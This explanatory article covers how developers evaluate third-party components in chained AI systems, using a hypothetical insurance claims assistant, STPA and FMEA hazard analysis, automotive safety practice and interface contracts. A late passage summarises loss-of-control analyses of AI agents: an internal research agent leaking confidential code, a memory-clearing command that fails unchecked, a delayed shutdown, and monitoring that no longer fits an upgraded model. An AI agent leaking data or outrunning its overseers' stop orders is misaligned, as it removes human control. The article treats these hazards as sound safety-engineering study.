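# How developers evaluate components they do not control in chained AI systems

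## Chained AI systems and the parts a developer does not control

A chained AI system is a product in which several models and programs handle a request in turn, each working on an earlier one's output. Researchers usually call it a compound AI system. The term first appeared in a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, according to the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025). Another survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), defines these systems by their use of multiple interacting components and notes that "language model pipeline" and "multi-agent system" often mean much the same thing.

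Developers build chains partly because a single model cannot look up a document that appeared after its training, and it spends the same effort on easy and hard requests. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) reports that a small, cheap model solved 78% of 100 school mathematics problems, while the rest needed models costing up to a hundred times more per query. In the paper's three case studies, chains came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single large model's accuracy, with response times up to 60% shorter and costs up to 71% lower.

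A component is any part of the chain that takes an input and gives an output, such as a model call, a prompt template (fixed text that wraps each request), a filter, or a retriever, which searches a document collection and passes the results to a model. The interface between two components is the point where the output of one becomes the input of the next. It includes both the format and the meaning of what is passed, though firms seldom write down the meaning. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a prompt template depends on assumptions about the shape of the text it will receive, and that no software tool records or enforces those assumptions.

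Upstream components produce a given component's inputs, and downstream components use its outputs. A supplier is a firm that provides a component the developer uses but does not control. These terms come from the study of supply chains, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes as networks of specialised firms that pass models and services from upstream suppliers to downstream users.

### An insurer's claims assistant

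In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a claims assistant for a home insurer. A customer writes that water came through the kitchen ceiling while the family was away for six weeks.

1. Firm A's hosted model turns the message into search queries, such as "escape of water" and "unoccupied home".
2. Firm B's service searches the insurer's policy documents and returns the best-matching clauses, among them one that excludes water damage once a home has stood empty for 30 days.
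3. The developer's own model reads the message and the clauses and drafts a decision.
4. Firm C's filter screens the draft and blocks it if, for instance, it discloses personal data.
5. An employee of the insurer reads the draft and approves or rejects it.

The drafting model is the component under test, which the developer owns and has to evaluate. Firms A and B are upstream of it, and Firm C and the employee are downstream. If Firm A's model leaves the six-week absence out of its queries, Firm B's service may not return the clause on empty homes. The drafting model will then recommend paying a claim that the policy excludes, even though it correctly interpreted all the text it received.

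### What can change outside the developer's control

Six things in the chain can change without any action by the developer. In the table, "seeing" a change means learning of it from a notice or from something in the response. "Fixing" something means holding it constant, usually by asking for a named version. A developer who can do neither can only observe the effects on outputs.

| What can change | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer fix it? |
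|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes, if the supplier announces it or names the version in the response | Yes, while the supplier still offers that version |
| Hidden prompt | Rarely; usually only the effects | No |
| Serving set-up | Only if the supplier reports it | No |
| Document collection | The returned passages, yes; the collection behind them, only if the supplier gives it a version | Only if the supplier offers a frozen copy |
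| Routing | Yes, if the response names the model that answered | Partly, by listing the permitted models |
| Withdrawal | Yes, usually in advance | No |

**Model version.** Some model names point to whatever version is newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates between 24 June and 24 November 2026 to the model behind one such name, "chat-latest", and the company recommends other models for production use. Cesarano and Monperrus consider a supplier that offers no choice of version. They stress that after an unwelcome update, the developer can restore its own earlier prompts and settings but not the supplier's earlier model. Not every supplier is this restrictive. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists many dated versions that customers could keep requesting until an announced shutdown date.

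**Hidden prompt.** A supplier may place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of the customer's input. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool Claude Code that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company removed the line on 20 April. Customers who called the models directly through the programming interface (API) were not affected because they write their own system prompts. The claims assistant's developer would be exposed to such changes if Firm A sold a finished query-writing service with its own system prompt.

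**Serving set-up.** The same model can answer differently depending on how it is served. Suppliers may store its parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, or change the software that spreads requests across machines. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Requesting a fixed model version gives little protection against such changes. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had weakened GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A claims assistant that used either model to read photographs of damage would have improved that day, but its earlier test results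 would have been out of date.

**Document collection.** Firm B can add, remove or re-index documents without changing any model in the chain. Its service cuts documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and searches an index of these lists. The index works only with the embedding model that built it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an operator who updates that model but keeps the old index gets no obvious error message. The developer can read the clauses that arrive but cannot tell from them whether the search missed a better one.

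**Routing.** A supplier may send a request to a different model from the one the customer named. Several Claude models include classifiers, small models that screen requests and can decline them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documentation describes a setting that retries a declined request on another model that Anthropic chooses. According to Anthropic's help pages, the setting is off unless API customers opt in. Anthropic does not publish the default routes for each model, but the response includes the name of the model that answered. Instead of using the default, a customer can list up to three fallback models it has tested.

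The model that answers a request can also change while the name the developer calls stays the same. In June 2026, biology requests to Claude Fable 5 that its classifiers flagged went to Opus 4.8 instead. In a later post on its biology safeguards, Anthropic gives the fallback as Opus 5. The software developer Simon Willison recounts how, for a short time after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also limited the model's effectiveness on some requests about building advanced AI without notifying the user, then apologised and made the safeguard visible. In a longer chain, the developer may not see even a switch that the provider discloses. If Firm A rents its model from another company, Firm A receives the name of the model that answered, and the developer learns it only if Firm A passes it on.

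Suppliers normally announce a model's retirement well in advance. OpenAI, for example, promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, safety and compliance permitting. But a supplier can also withdraw a model without notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers on 12 June that the company had to disable the model abruptly, hours after the order arrived. Access returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

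### Why the two usual evaluations fall short

Developers can test the whole chain or one part alone. A whole-chain test of the claims assistant would run several hundred past claims from message to screened draft and compare the results with experienced claims handlers' decisions. This measures what the insurer cares about, but if the share of correct decisions fell from 94% to 88% within a fortnight, developers couldn't tell from the score which part of the chain to investigate.

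Cesarano and Monperrus sketch such a case. A product that answers from retrieved documents starts giving worse answers, and in the same two weeks three things have changed: the document index (after an embedding update), a filter's strictness, and the system prompt. Response times and error rates look normal. In ordinary software, a mismatch between parts tends to stop the program with a message that points to the fault. Here, the next component accepts the poorer input and produces something plausible from it. Without a record of which versions produced each answer, the team has three possible causes to investigate and may notice the decline only after many complaints.

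A steady score can also hide a fault. Firm B's service might begin to return clauses from an outdated policy while Firm C's filter blocks most drafts that quote them. The number of wrong decisions reaching the employee would barely change. If Firm C then relaxed its filter, errors would rise sharply, and the developer would naturally blame the filter rather than Firm B's service.

Testing the drafting model alone avoids this confusion, since the developer chooses the inputs and knows the right answer for each. But those inputs may differ from what the model receives in the real chain. A developer who writes test cases by hand will tend to supply complete, current clauses in a sensible order, whereas Firm B's service may deliver half a clause, or the right clause in ninth place behind eight irrelevant ones. The developer may also spend effort on inputs that the real chain never delivers. Similarly,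 the Singapore AI Safety Institute says in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that a model with strong public benchmark scores may still fail once a developer combines it with particular data, filters and retrieval. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) warns that suppliers' weaknesses can interact and affect the final system in ways that are hard to deduce from each supplier separately.

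Doing both kinds of test is better than doing one, but a fault can still pass both. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would discard a session's older reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the tool forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic traced the fault to the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended reasoning. The change had passed unit tests, which check pieces of code separately, end-to-end tests and several code reviews. Finding the cause took more than a week because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic owned and could inspect all three parts, whereas the developer of the claims assistant owns only one of four, not counting the employee.

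When a system underperforms, Singapore AISI recommend testing components and reading logs to find the stage where the failure arises. This is sound advice for anyone who has the logs, but in the claims assistant, the record of how Firm B's service ranked the clauses belongs to Firm B.

### Cascades across components and across firms

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), give a general account of what these two levels of testing miss, which they call the cascade. Components act on one another through a series of inputs and outputs, and their effects accumulate. Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes a response based on that classification.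 The employee's passing stress ends up in a formal report. Each step is defensible given the input it received, so a test of any single step could find no fault.

Each component in a chain makes its own change. Some components add information, as Firm B's service does, and some remove it, as Firm C's filter does. Others change how a model behaves, bring in a user's history or reformat the result. These effects can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another. If Firm A's model had a hidden prompt to keep its queries short, but Firm B's search worked best on long ones, the clauses could get worse even though each firm met its own standard.

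The same chain is also what Neumann and Singh call a cascade of stakeholders, meaning the firms and people who each see and control only their own part. This view matters when deciding who must correct a mistake. A customer who is wrongly refused a payment complains to the insurer, and the insurer turns to the developer. The developer can show that its model followed the clauses it was given. But neither the insurer nor the developer can tell from its own records whether the right clause was missing because of Firm A's query or Firm B's index.

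Neumann and Singh name three obstacles to auditing such chains.

- **Parts that do not separate cleanly.** They borrow a comparison with soup: an inspector can lift one ingredient out of a salad, but in a soup the ingredients have blended, and the bad taste may come from the combination. Loops and repeated calls between components have this effect.
- **Opacity.** Each party has a limited view, and what looks like one component from outside may be several. A content-moderation service is a single box to its customer; inside there may be a model, further filters and a queue for human review. Publishing a model's parameters helps only in part, because the software around the model can stay closed.
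- **Chains assembled at run time.** A moderation result may decide which component comes next, and an AI agent may pick its own tools for each task. If the claims assistant sent blocked drafts back for rewriting, some claims would pass through the drafting model twice, and a test set in which the filter blocked nothing would never exercise that path.

Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual. They ran no experiment and audited no deployed system, and their chatbot is hypothetical. They cite earlier evidence that performance degrades along sequences of small models, but it would take experiments to establish how far errors spread in a given chain. They write that unintended failures become "inevitable" when components interact in ways no single party can observe, but their reasoning shows only that such failures are possible and easy to miss, not how common or serious they are.

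They also concede that some mechanisms can still be separated and audited individually. The claims assistant can be audited this way at one point, where Firm B's clauses reach the drafting model as plain text. The developer cannot see how Firm B's service chose the clauses, but it can store every one and replay it later.

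## Analysing hazards when several firms own the parts

Before a developer decides what to store, replay and test, it needs a hazard analysis to identify which events in the chain could do harm. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects on the larger system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the decisions and commands that could cause it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, began developing STPA in 2004 for complex systems, especially those that depend on software, where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

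### STPA on the claims assistant

The first step is to name the losses. A loss is harm to anything that someone with a stake in the system values, such as life, money or privacy. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE, which recommends four to six losses and at most ten. The claims assistant has at least these four:

- L1: The insurer pays a claim that the policy excludes.
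- L2: A customer does not receive money that the policy owes them.
- L3: Someone sees personal data they have no right to see.
- L4: The insurer loses the trust of its customers or its regulator.

The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The analyst lists three for the claims assistant and describes each without referring to a faulty part. In H1, the drafting model writes a recommendation without having read a clause that decides the claim (leading to L1, L2 or L4). In H2, a draft containing another customer's data leaves the chain (L3, L4). In H3, a claim waits in the chain past the insurer's deadline (L2, L4).

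The analyst also has to draw a boundary around the system. PHASE includes the parts that the designers have some control over. This rule is awkward for the developer, which fully controls its own software, can influence Firm B's search service only through the settings of its requests, and has no control over Firm B's index. But drawing the boundary around the developer's software alone would exclude the decisions at Firm B that can cause H1. The analysis below therefore includes the firms and their staff as well as the programs.

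The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller is a person, firm or program that gives commands, and feedback is the information it receives about the result. The table shows the main links in the claims assistant. It omits the engineers at Firms A and C, whose rows would resemble those for Firm B's engineers.

| Controller | What it controls | What feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
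| Insurer | Sets the rules and deadlines the developer must meet | Complaints and monthly payment totals |
| Developer's engineers | Choose the settings for requests to Firms A, B and C | Release notes, error messages and replies from support staff |
| Firm B's engineers | Set how many clauses the search returns, and in what order | Firm B's own search-quality scores |
| Developer's software | Gives the drafting model its instructions, the customer's message and the clauses | The draft |
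| Firm C's filter | Blocks or passes each draft | None, unless someone reports a wrong decision |
| Insurer's employee | Approves or rejects each draft | Later complaints and audits |

Firm B's engineers know how well their search performs, but not how much text the developer's software can pass on. The developer's engineers learn of a new setting at Firm B only if Firm B announces it.

In the third step of STPA, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. The analyst considers four possibilities: the command is missing, it is given wrongly, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or too short a time. Cases that could lead to a hazard are called unsafe control actions.

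| Command | Missing | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's software gives the drafting model its clauses | The search times out and the model drafts without any | The clause that decides the claim is not among them | The software fetched them before the policy changed | The software keeps using them after the customer corrects the dates |
| Firm B's engineers change the number of clauses | They leave it too low for long policies | They raise it above what the developer's software can pass on | They change it before the developer has tested the new setting | They leave a trial setting running for weeks |
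| Employee approves a draft | A valid claim waits past the deadline | The draft overlooks an exclusion | The employee approves it before the filter has finished | Does not apply |

An analysis that covered only software would omit the second row. At this stage, the analyst does not consider how likely each entry is or whether a safeguard already exists.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. A common cause is a flaw in the picture of the system that a controller acts on, which STPA calls the process model. This is a belief if the controller is a person, or an assumption that a programmer built in if it is a program.

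### An exclusion clause lost between two firms

Suppose Firm B promises in its documentation to return up to 20 relevant clauses per search, but does not mention their order. For a year its service has returned five, in the order they appear in the policy. At about 200 words each, they total 1,000 words. To limit costs, the developer caps the drafting model's input at 3,000 words. The instructions and the customer's message take up 600, leaving 2,400 for clauses. The developer's software drops any text beyond the cap, but so far no input has exceeded it.

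Firm B then raises the number of clauses to 20. Its own tests show an improvement, since a search that returns more clauses misses fewer relevant ones. When the family with the damaged ceiling claims, the service returns 20 clauses, or about 4,000 words, and the developer's software keeps only the first 12. This policy puts its exclusions at the end, so the software drops the exclusion for homes that have stood empty for 30 days, which is seventeenth in the list. The 12 clauses that the drafting model receives do cover the damage, and it recommends payment. Firm C's filter finds no personal data to block. The employee checks the draft against the same 12 clauses, finds that they support it, and approves the payment.

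The insurer has paid a claim that the policy excludes (L1), even though every part met its specification. Firm B returned no more than 20 relevant clauses. The developer's software kept to its cap, and the model, the filter and the employee worked correctly on what they received. If Firm B had still been returning five clauses, with the exclusion among them, the model would have read the exclusion.

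In PHASE, the analyst describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the command, what is wrong with the command, the circumstances and the hazard. Here the developer's software (controller) gives the drafting model its clauses (command) but leaves out the deciding one (wrongly given) when the search returns more text than the cap allows (circumstances), which leads to H1 (hazard). The loss scenario has several causes. The developer's engineers assumed that the clauses would always fit within the cap. The software kept no record of what it dropped, so nothing corrected that assumption. Firm B's engineers judged their change by a score that measured only their own service.

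Each cause suggests a safety requirement:

1. The developer's software must stop and raise an alert when the clauses exceed the cap.
2. The employee's screen must show how many clauses the search returned and how many the model read.
3. Firm B must give notice before it changes the number or order of clauses.

The third requirement depends on contract terms that Firm B may refuse, but the first would have prevented this loss without Firm B's help. However, if many claims return long lists, the first requirement would stop each of them and could make some miss the deadline, which is H3. The analyst therefore has to repeat the third step with the new rule.

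The first requirement would not help if the search missed the exclusion because Firm A's queries omitted the family's absence.

### FMEA on the same chain

For an FMEA, the analyst lists the parts, what each is for, and how each could fail. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 125 and is used to decide which failures to deal with first. The scores below are illustrative.

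| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Hard to detect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's model | Leaves the absence out of its queries | Search misses the exclusion | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Firm B's service | Returns clauses from an outdated policy | Draft applies the wrong terms | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Drafting model | Misreads an exclusion | Wrong recommendation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
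| Firm C's filter | Passes another customer's data | Breach of privacy | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Firm B's service | Times out | Claim waits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

This gives the developer an order in which to do the work, which STPA does not. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case method. An analyst who has used it to find 40 unsafe control actions still needs another way to decide which to address first.

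The FMEA table does not include the lost exclusion clause. When the analyst lists ways Firm B's search could fail, returning 20 relevant clauses is not among them, because Firm B promised to do that. The analyst also doesn't count keeping the input under 3,000 words as a failure of the developer's software, because the developer wrote it to do that. A careful analyst might still enter "drops a clause that matters", and lists of typical failures can help. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes timeouts and changes to an API or its data format among the failures to look for, but these don't describe this case, in which Firm B sent a longer list in the same format.

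The loss also required both a longer list and a fixed cap, neither of which does harm alone. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes FMEA's restriction to a single cause for each effect as a general limitation.

### What each method finds and what it costs

Sulaman's team applied FMEA and STPA to a system that brakes a car when the driver ignores a collision warning. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common. None of the eight hazards that only FMEA found involved interactions between components. For the shared hazards, STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed messages. The researchers attributed this detail to STPA's fixed list of questions. However, a different researcher carried out each analysis. The one who used FMEA had 20 years of industrial experience and the other had no more than five, so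 the comparison reflects the analysts as well as the methods.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and a third method to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. Groups using STPA found an average of 44% of the safety requirements identified with any of the methods, and groups using FMEA found 33%. STPA took 116 minutes and FMEA 94. Sessions were limited to two hours, so the STPA groups may have needed more time. Nobody had a complete list of requirements, so the percentages are relative to what the students found between them.

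A real analysis can take months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and fixing these sooner would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. An analyst can limit the later steps to a single loss, but still needs a detailed control diagram. In a chain of several firms, much of the work will be finding out what goes in that diagram.

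In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues tried to save time by having a language model generate candidate loss scenarios. They caution that such help can skew which scenarios an analyst considers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an analysis tool of this kind and finds hazards that include unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors. A developer who uses such a tool adds another supplier's model to the analysis.

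FMEA's severity ratings can also help once a system is running. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used them to sort faults in an early-stage system that processes audit documents in several steps. Over 220 runs on synthetic documents, fixed rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and 243 serious ones to people. Runs on documents with planted errors looked no different from clean runs, because known defects in the connections between steps hid the difference. The study covered a single immature system, but it suggests that a developer should check the connections before measuring how accurate each component is.

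A small developer could reasonably make an FMEA table covering every component and run STPA on the one or two most serious losses. For the claims assistant, those would probably be wrong decisions on claims.

### Trials of STPA on AI systems

Rismani's team developed PHASE by applying STPA to three systems. The first is a linear regression model, designed in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second, in Canada, learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a diabetic patient. The third is a group of image generators that artists use to make storyboards. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Information on the sepsis model came mainly from a published paper and one meeting with the project team. The insulin case involved monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months,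 and the storyboard case involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

The four steps of STPA worked on all three systems, but the researchers had to change how they applied some steps. They found that an AI component does not always have a fixed place in the control diagram. A sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model is in effect a controller. Similarly, if the insurer told its employees to approve every draft that passed the filter, the drafting model would be deciding claims, and the last row of the control table would no longer describe a real check.

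Many loss scenarios began with feedback that never reached the people who needed it. Teams that built image models often used datasets that another group had collected, and had no way to report problems to that group. Other scenarios arose when retraining or an update changed a model's capabilities and the safeguards were no longer adequate. Both problems are likely to be worse between firms than within one.

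The three cases show that the method is workable, but the researchers did not run a second method for comparison or follow the systems to see which hazards occurred. They also chose the cases partly because they could work closely with the teams involved. The developer of the claims assistant cannot work that closely with Firm B.

Mylius worked from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The analysis lists 18 hazards and follows one of them, a leak of confidential code, through four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, a bug stops a command from clearing the agent's memory, and nothing checks whether the command worked. In another, staff delay a shutdown because they are under pressure to finish their research. The original sketch did not claim to be complete,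 and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Carlucci's team used STPA and two related methods on a coding agent at a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Several of the hazards came from delay, because a correct order to stop the agent does no good if it arrives after the damage. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise predicts that timing will be especially difficult where an AI system works faster than the people in charge of it. An insurer that audits its payments once a month could pay a month's worth of excluded claims before anyone noticed the missing clause.

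One of the related methods showed that when a company upgrades its model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old version. The developer of the claims assistant would face the same problem whenever Firm A updated its model, and might not know about the update.

Both studies limited their analysis to a single company, so neither had to deal with a supplier that doesn't disclose its settings. Carlucci's team add that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams from the same material. PHASE recommends having several people do the analysis and compare their lists. In a chained system, at least one of them should come from a supplier, if one is willing to take part.

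*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case where several firms own the parts. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, revealing the appointment. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email tools both work as intended.

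The researchers used an analysis based on STPA to derive a requirement that such emails leave out private information. They turned it into a rule that a program can enforce: data marked private must not reach an email to someone who lacks the right to see it. They then checked a formal model of the agent by computer. The check quickly found leaks without the rules, but once the researchers added them, it found none in any sequence of steps up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee depends on correct labels on the data and tools. The researchers would trust labels on a company's own tools, but for tools from an open market they call for trusted vendors or some form of certification. The developer would likewise have to rely on its suppliers for correct labels.

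### How the car industry divides the analysis

Carmakers have long bought safety-related parts from other firms, and ISO 26262, their main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, covers how to share the analysis. The carmaker usually identifies hazards for the whole vehicle, because a part's effect on safety depends on how the rest of the car uses it. The carmaker then passes requirements down to its suppliers.

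ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends this approach to parts that contain AI. It keeps hazard analysis at the vehicle level and includes a worked example of STPA. It gives no detailed requirements for acceptably low risk, on the grounds that AI's uses are too varied and the technology is changing too fast. Each project has to make its own argument that the AI is safe.

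Often a supplier designs a part before it has a buyer. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. A firm that makes a camera for automatic braking, for example, might proceed as follows:

1. It assumes what a future car will require of the camera, such as detecting a pedestrian at 50 metres.
2. It writes down the conditions that the rest of the car must meet, such as keeping the lens free of ice and ignoring any image more than a tenth of a second old. These are the assumptions of use.
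3. It designs and tests the camera against the assumed requirements, and gives buyers the assumptions along with the evidence.
4. The carmaker, as integrator, checks each assumption against the actual car. If one does not hold, the carmaker or the supplier has to change something, or show that the difference does not matter.

The supplier's safety claim holds only where its assumptions hold, so there is a limit to what anyone can certify about a part alone. If Firm B had worked this way, its assumptions of use might have included "The caller can accept 20 clauses of any length, in any order." The developer would have compared this with its 3,000-word cap and found the conflict before the first claim, while the service was still returning five clauses.

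ISO 26262 requires firms that develop a system together to sign a development interface agreement. The agreement names the people responsible for safety at each firm, divides the tasks between the firms and lists the documents they must exchange. For the claims assistant, the developer and the insurer would naturally do the hazard analysis, because they know the consequences of a wrong decision. Firm B would state its limits and announce changes to them. If a clause went missing, the developer would supply the clauses it had stored, and Firm B would supply its record of the search.

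### Where the model for cars fits badly

The camera's maker can write useful assumptions because it knows roughly what the camera is for. The supplier of a general-purpose language model does not know whether a customer will use it to write search queries for insurance claims, summarise medical notes or draft birthday cards. It could state a few technical limits, such as the maximum input length, but any other assumption that covered every use would be too vague ("a competent person checks important outputs") for an integrator to check against a particular system.

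Doshi's team chose a calendar agent because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements for them. In the storyboard case, Rismani's team found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too loose for them to tell which hazards anyone could control. They drew it instead around making and publishing one kind of output, which let them identify real controls, including the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

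The standard's approach also assumes that the part doesn't change after the integrator checks it. A camera supplier that changes its design gives the new version its own number and evidence. But a hosted model can change under the same name, so an assumption that held when the integrator checked it may fail a month later. Most customers also rent such models on standard terms, without anything like a development interface agreement. Negotiated contracts and the duty to cooperate that EU law places on some suppliers may each fill part of the gap.

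The fit therefore varies by supplier. Firm B sells a search service with a fairly narrow purpose, so it could reasonably publish assumptions of use, and Firm C could do the same for its filter. Firm A is unlikely to do so if it only rents out a general-purpose model. In that case, the developer has to write the assumptions for its own use of the model. It might assume that Firm A's model always returns at least one query, keeps each query under 30 words, and includes any period of absence that the customer mentions. The developer can test all three, but Firm A has not promised that any of them will remain true.

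## Specifying each interface and agreeing it with the supplier

An interface contract is a written statement of what one component must deliver and what the next may assume, with checks for both. Ideally the supplier agrees to it, which turns the developer's assumptions about the supplier into commitments, but the developer can run many of the checks without that agreement.

### Four kinds of interface failure

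An interface can fail in its format, its meaning, its statistics or its timing. The examples in the table all concern what Firm B's service sends to the drafting model.

| Kind | Example | Check that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The clause number disappears, or a sum of money arrives as text instead of a number | A test of each response against a list of required fields and types |
| Meaning | "Valid from" used to give the date a clause took effect and now gives the date Firm B indexed it | Comparison with known answers or a second source |
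| Statistics | Every response is valid, but the share that include an exclusion falls from 70% to 40% | Comparison of many responses with an earlier sample |
| Timing | A response comes too late, or comes from an index older than the latest policy change | A clock for lateness and a date on the data for staleness |

Format failures are the easiest to catch. Software can check each response against a schema, which lists the required fields and their types, and reject a bad response before the next component reads it. *StateRAG* (2026) defines schemas for the inputs and outputs of the parts of a retrieval system. Its retriever, for instance, must return a ranked list of passage identifiers. Without such checks, small differences can cause large errors. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a confidence threshold that changed very slightly as it passed between programs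 in two languages. A strict equality test then failed, and the system silently dropped 23% of its results.

A schema can't detect a change of meaning, because the new value still has the right type. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) includes a sample evaluation report, which may be illustrative, for a component that summarises support tickets and rates their urgency. After a model upgrade, the share of outputs that fitted the schema fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%, but agreement with the scoring guide fell from 97.4% to 91.2%. Nine tickets of the highest urgency were given the second-highest rating, which is also a valid value for that field.

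In a statistical failure, each response looks acceptable on its own. Paul and Nandy report a case in which a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model while the old model still encoded the queries. The average similarity score between queries and passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41. One low score could just mean a difficult question, but an average that low was a clear warning, and nobody was monitoring it. The retriever still returned the usual number of passages, but they were irrelevant, and the generator wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

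Timing failures can spread quickly. In eight of the ten timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy collected, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. Stale data is harder to notice because the response arrives promptly and is well formed.

### A contract for Firm B's clauses

Interface contracts come from Design by Contract, a method Bertrand Meyer devised for ordinary software. In this method, a precondition must hold before a component starts work, and a guarantee must hold when it finishes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the method to AI agents. It separates hard limits, where a single breach breaks the contract, from soft limits, which a component may miss briefly if it recovers. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) focuses more on how a company writes and maintains such contracts. The contract below draws on both, and its numbers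 are illustrative.

| Part | Rule | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | R01. The developer's software sends one to five queries, each under 30 words. | Format |
| Precondition | R02. It also sends the policy number and the date of the damage. | Format |
| Guarantee | R03. Firm B returns whole clauses, each with its number, its policy version and the date it took effect. | Format, meaning |
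| Guarantee | R04. Firm B returns at most 2,400 words, puts the most relevant clauses first, and gives the number of relevant clauses it left out. | Format |
| Guarantee | R05. Firm B reports one of four statuses: clauses found, nothing found, search failed, or index out of date. | Meaning, timing |
| Guarantee | R06. On 500 past claims that both firms have chosen, the search returns the deciding clause at least 97% of the time. | Meaning |
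| Handoff | R07. The developer's software passes the clauses to the drafting model without changing their text, numbers or versions. | Format, meaning |
| Hard limit | R08. Every clause comes from the customer's own policy, in the version that applied on the date of the damage. | Meaning, timing |
| Hard limit | R09. The status is "clauses found" and the number left out is zero. | Meaning, timing |
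| Soft limit | R10. The response arrives within three seconds. | Timing |
| Soft limit | R11. In any week, the share of responses that include an exclusion stays within five percentage points of its level in the acceptance tests. | Statistics |
| Breach | R12. After a breach of R08 or R09, the software withholds the clauses from the drafting model and sends the claim to the employee with the reason. | |
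| Breach | R13. After a breach of R10, the software tries twice more and then follows R12. | |
| Breach | R14. After a breach of R11, the developer tells Firm B within one working day, and Firm B supplies its search records within three. | |

This contract would have prevented the loss of the exclusion for empty homes. Firm B would have returned about 12 of its 20 clauses and reported leaving out eight. Under R09 and R12, the employee would have received the claim with that warning and could have opened the full policy.

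The four statuses in R05 follow Song, who warns against treating missing evidence as proof that something does not exist. If Firm B's service finds no exclusion, the policy may not contain one, or the search may have missed it. Song would have each contract state whether an empty result counts as a "no", depending on how completely the source covers the subject. An empty result from a full register of policyholders might count, but one from a search by similarity of meaning does not, so R09 sends these claims to a person.

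Song also distinguishes three ways for a component to stop without answering. It can abstain because evidence is missing, escalate the decision to a responsible person, or ask the user to clarify the request. A developer who records all three as "no decision" can't tell whether the problem was in Firm B's index, the risk of the claim or the customer's message.

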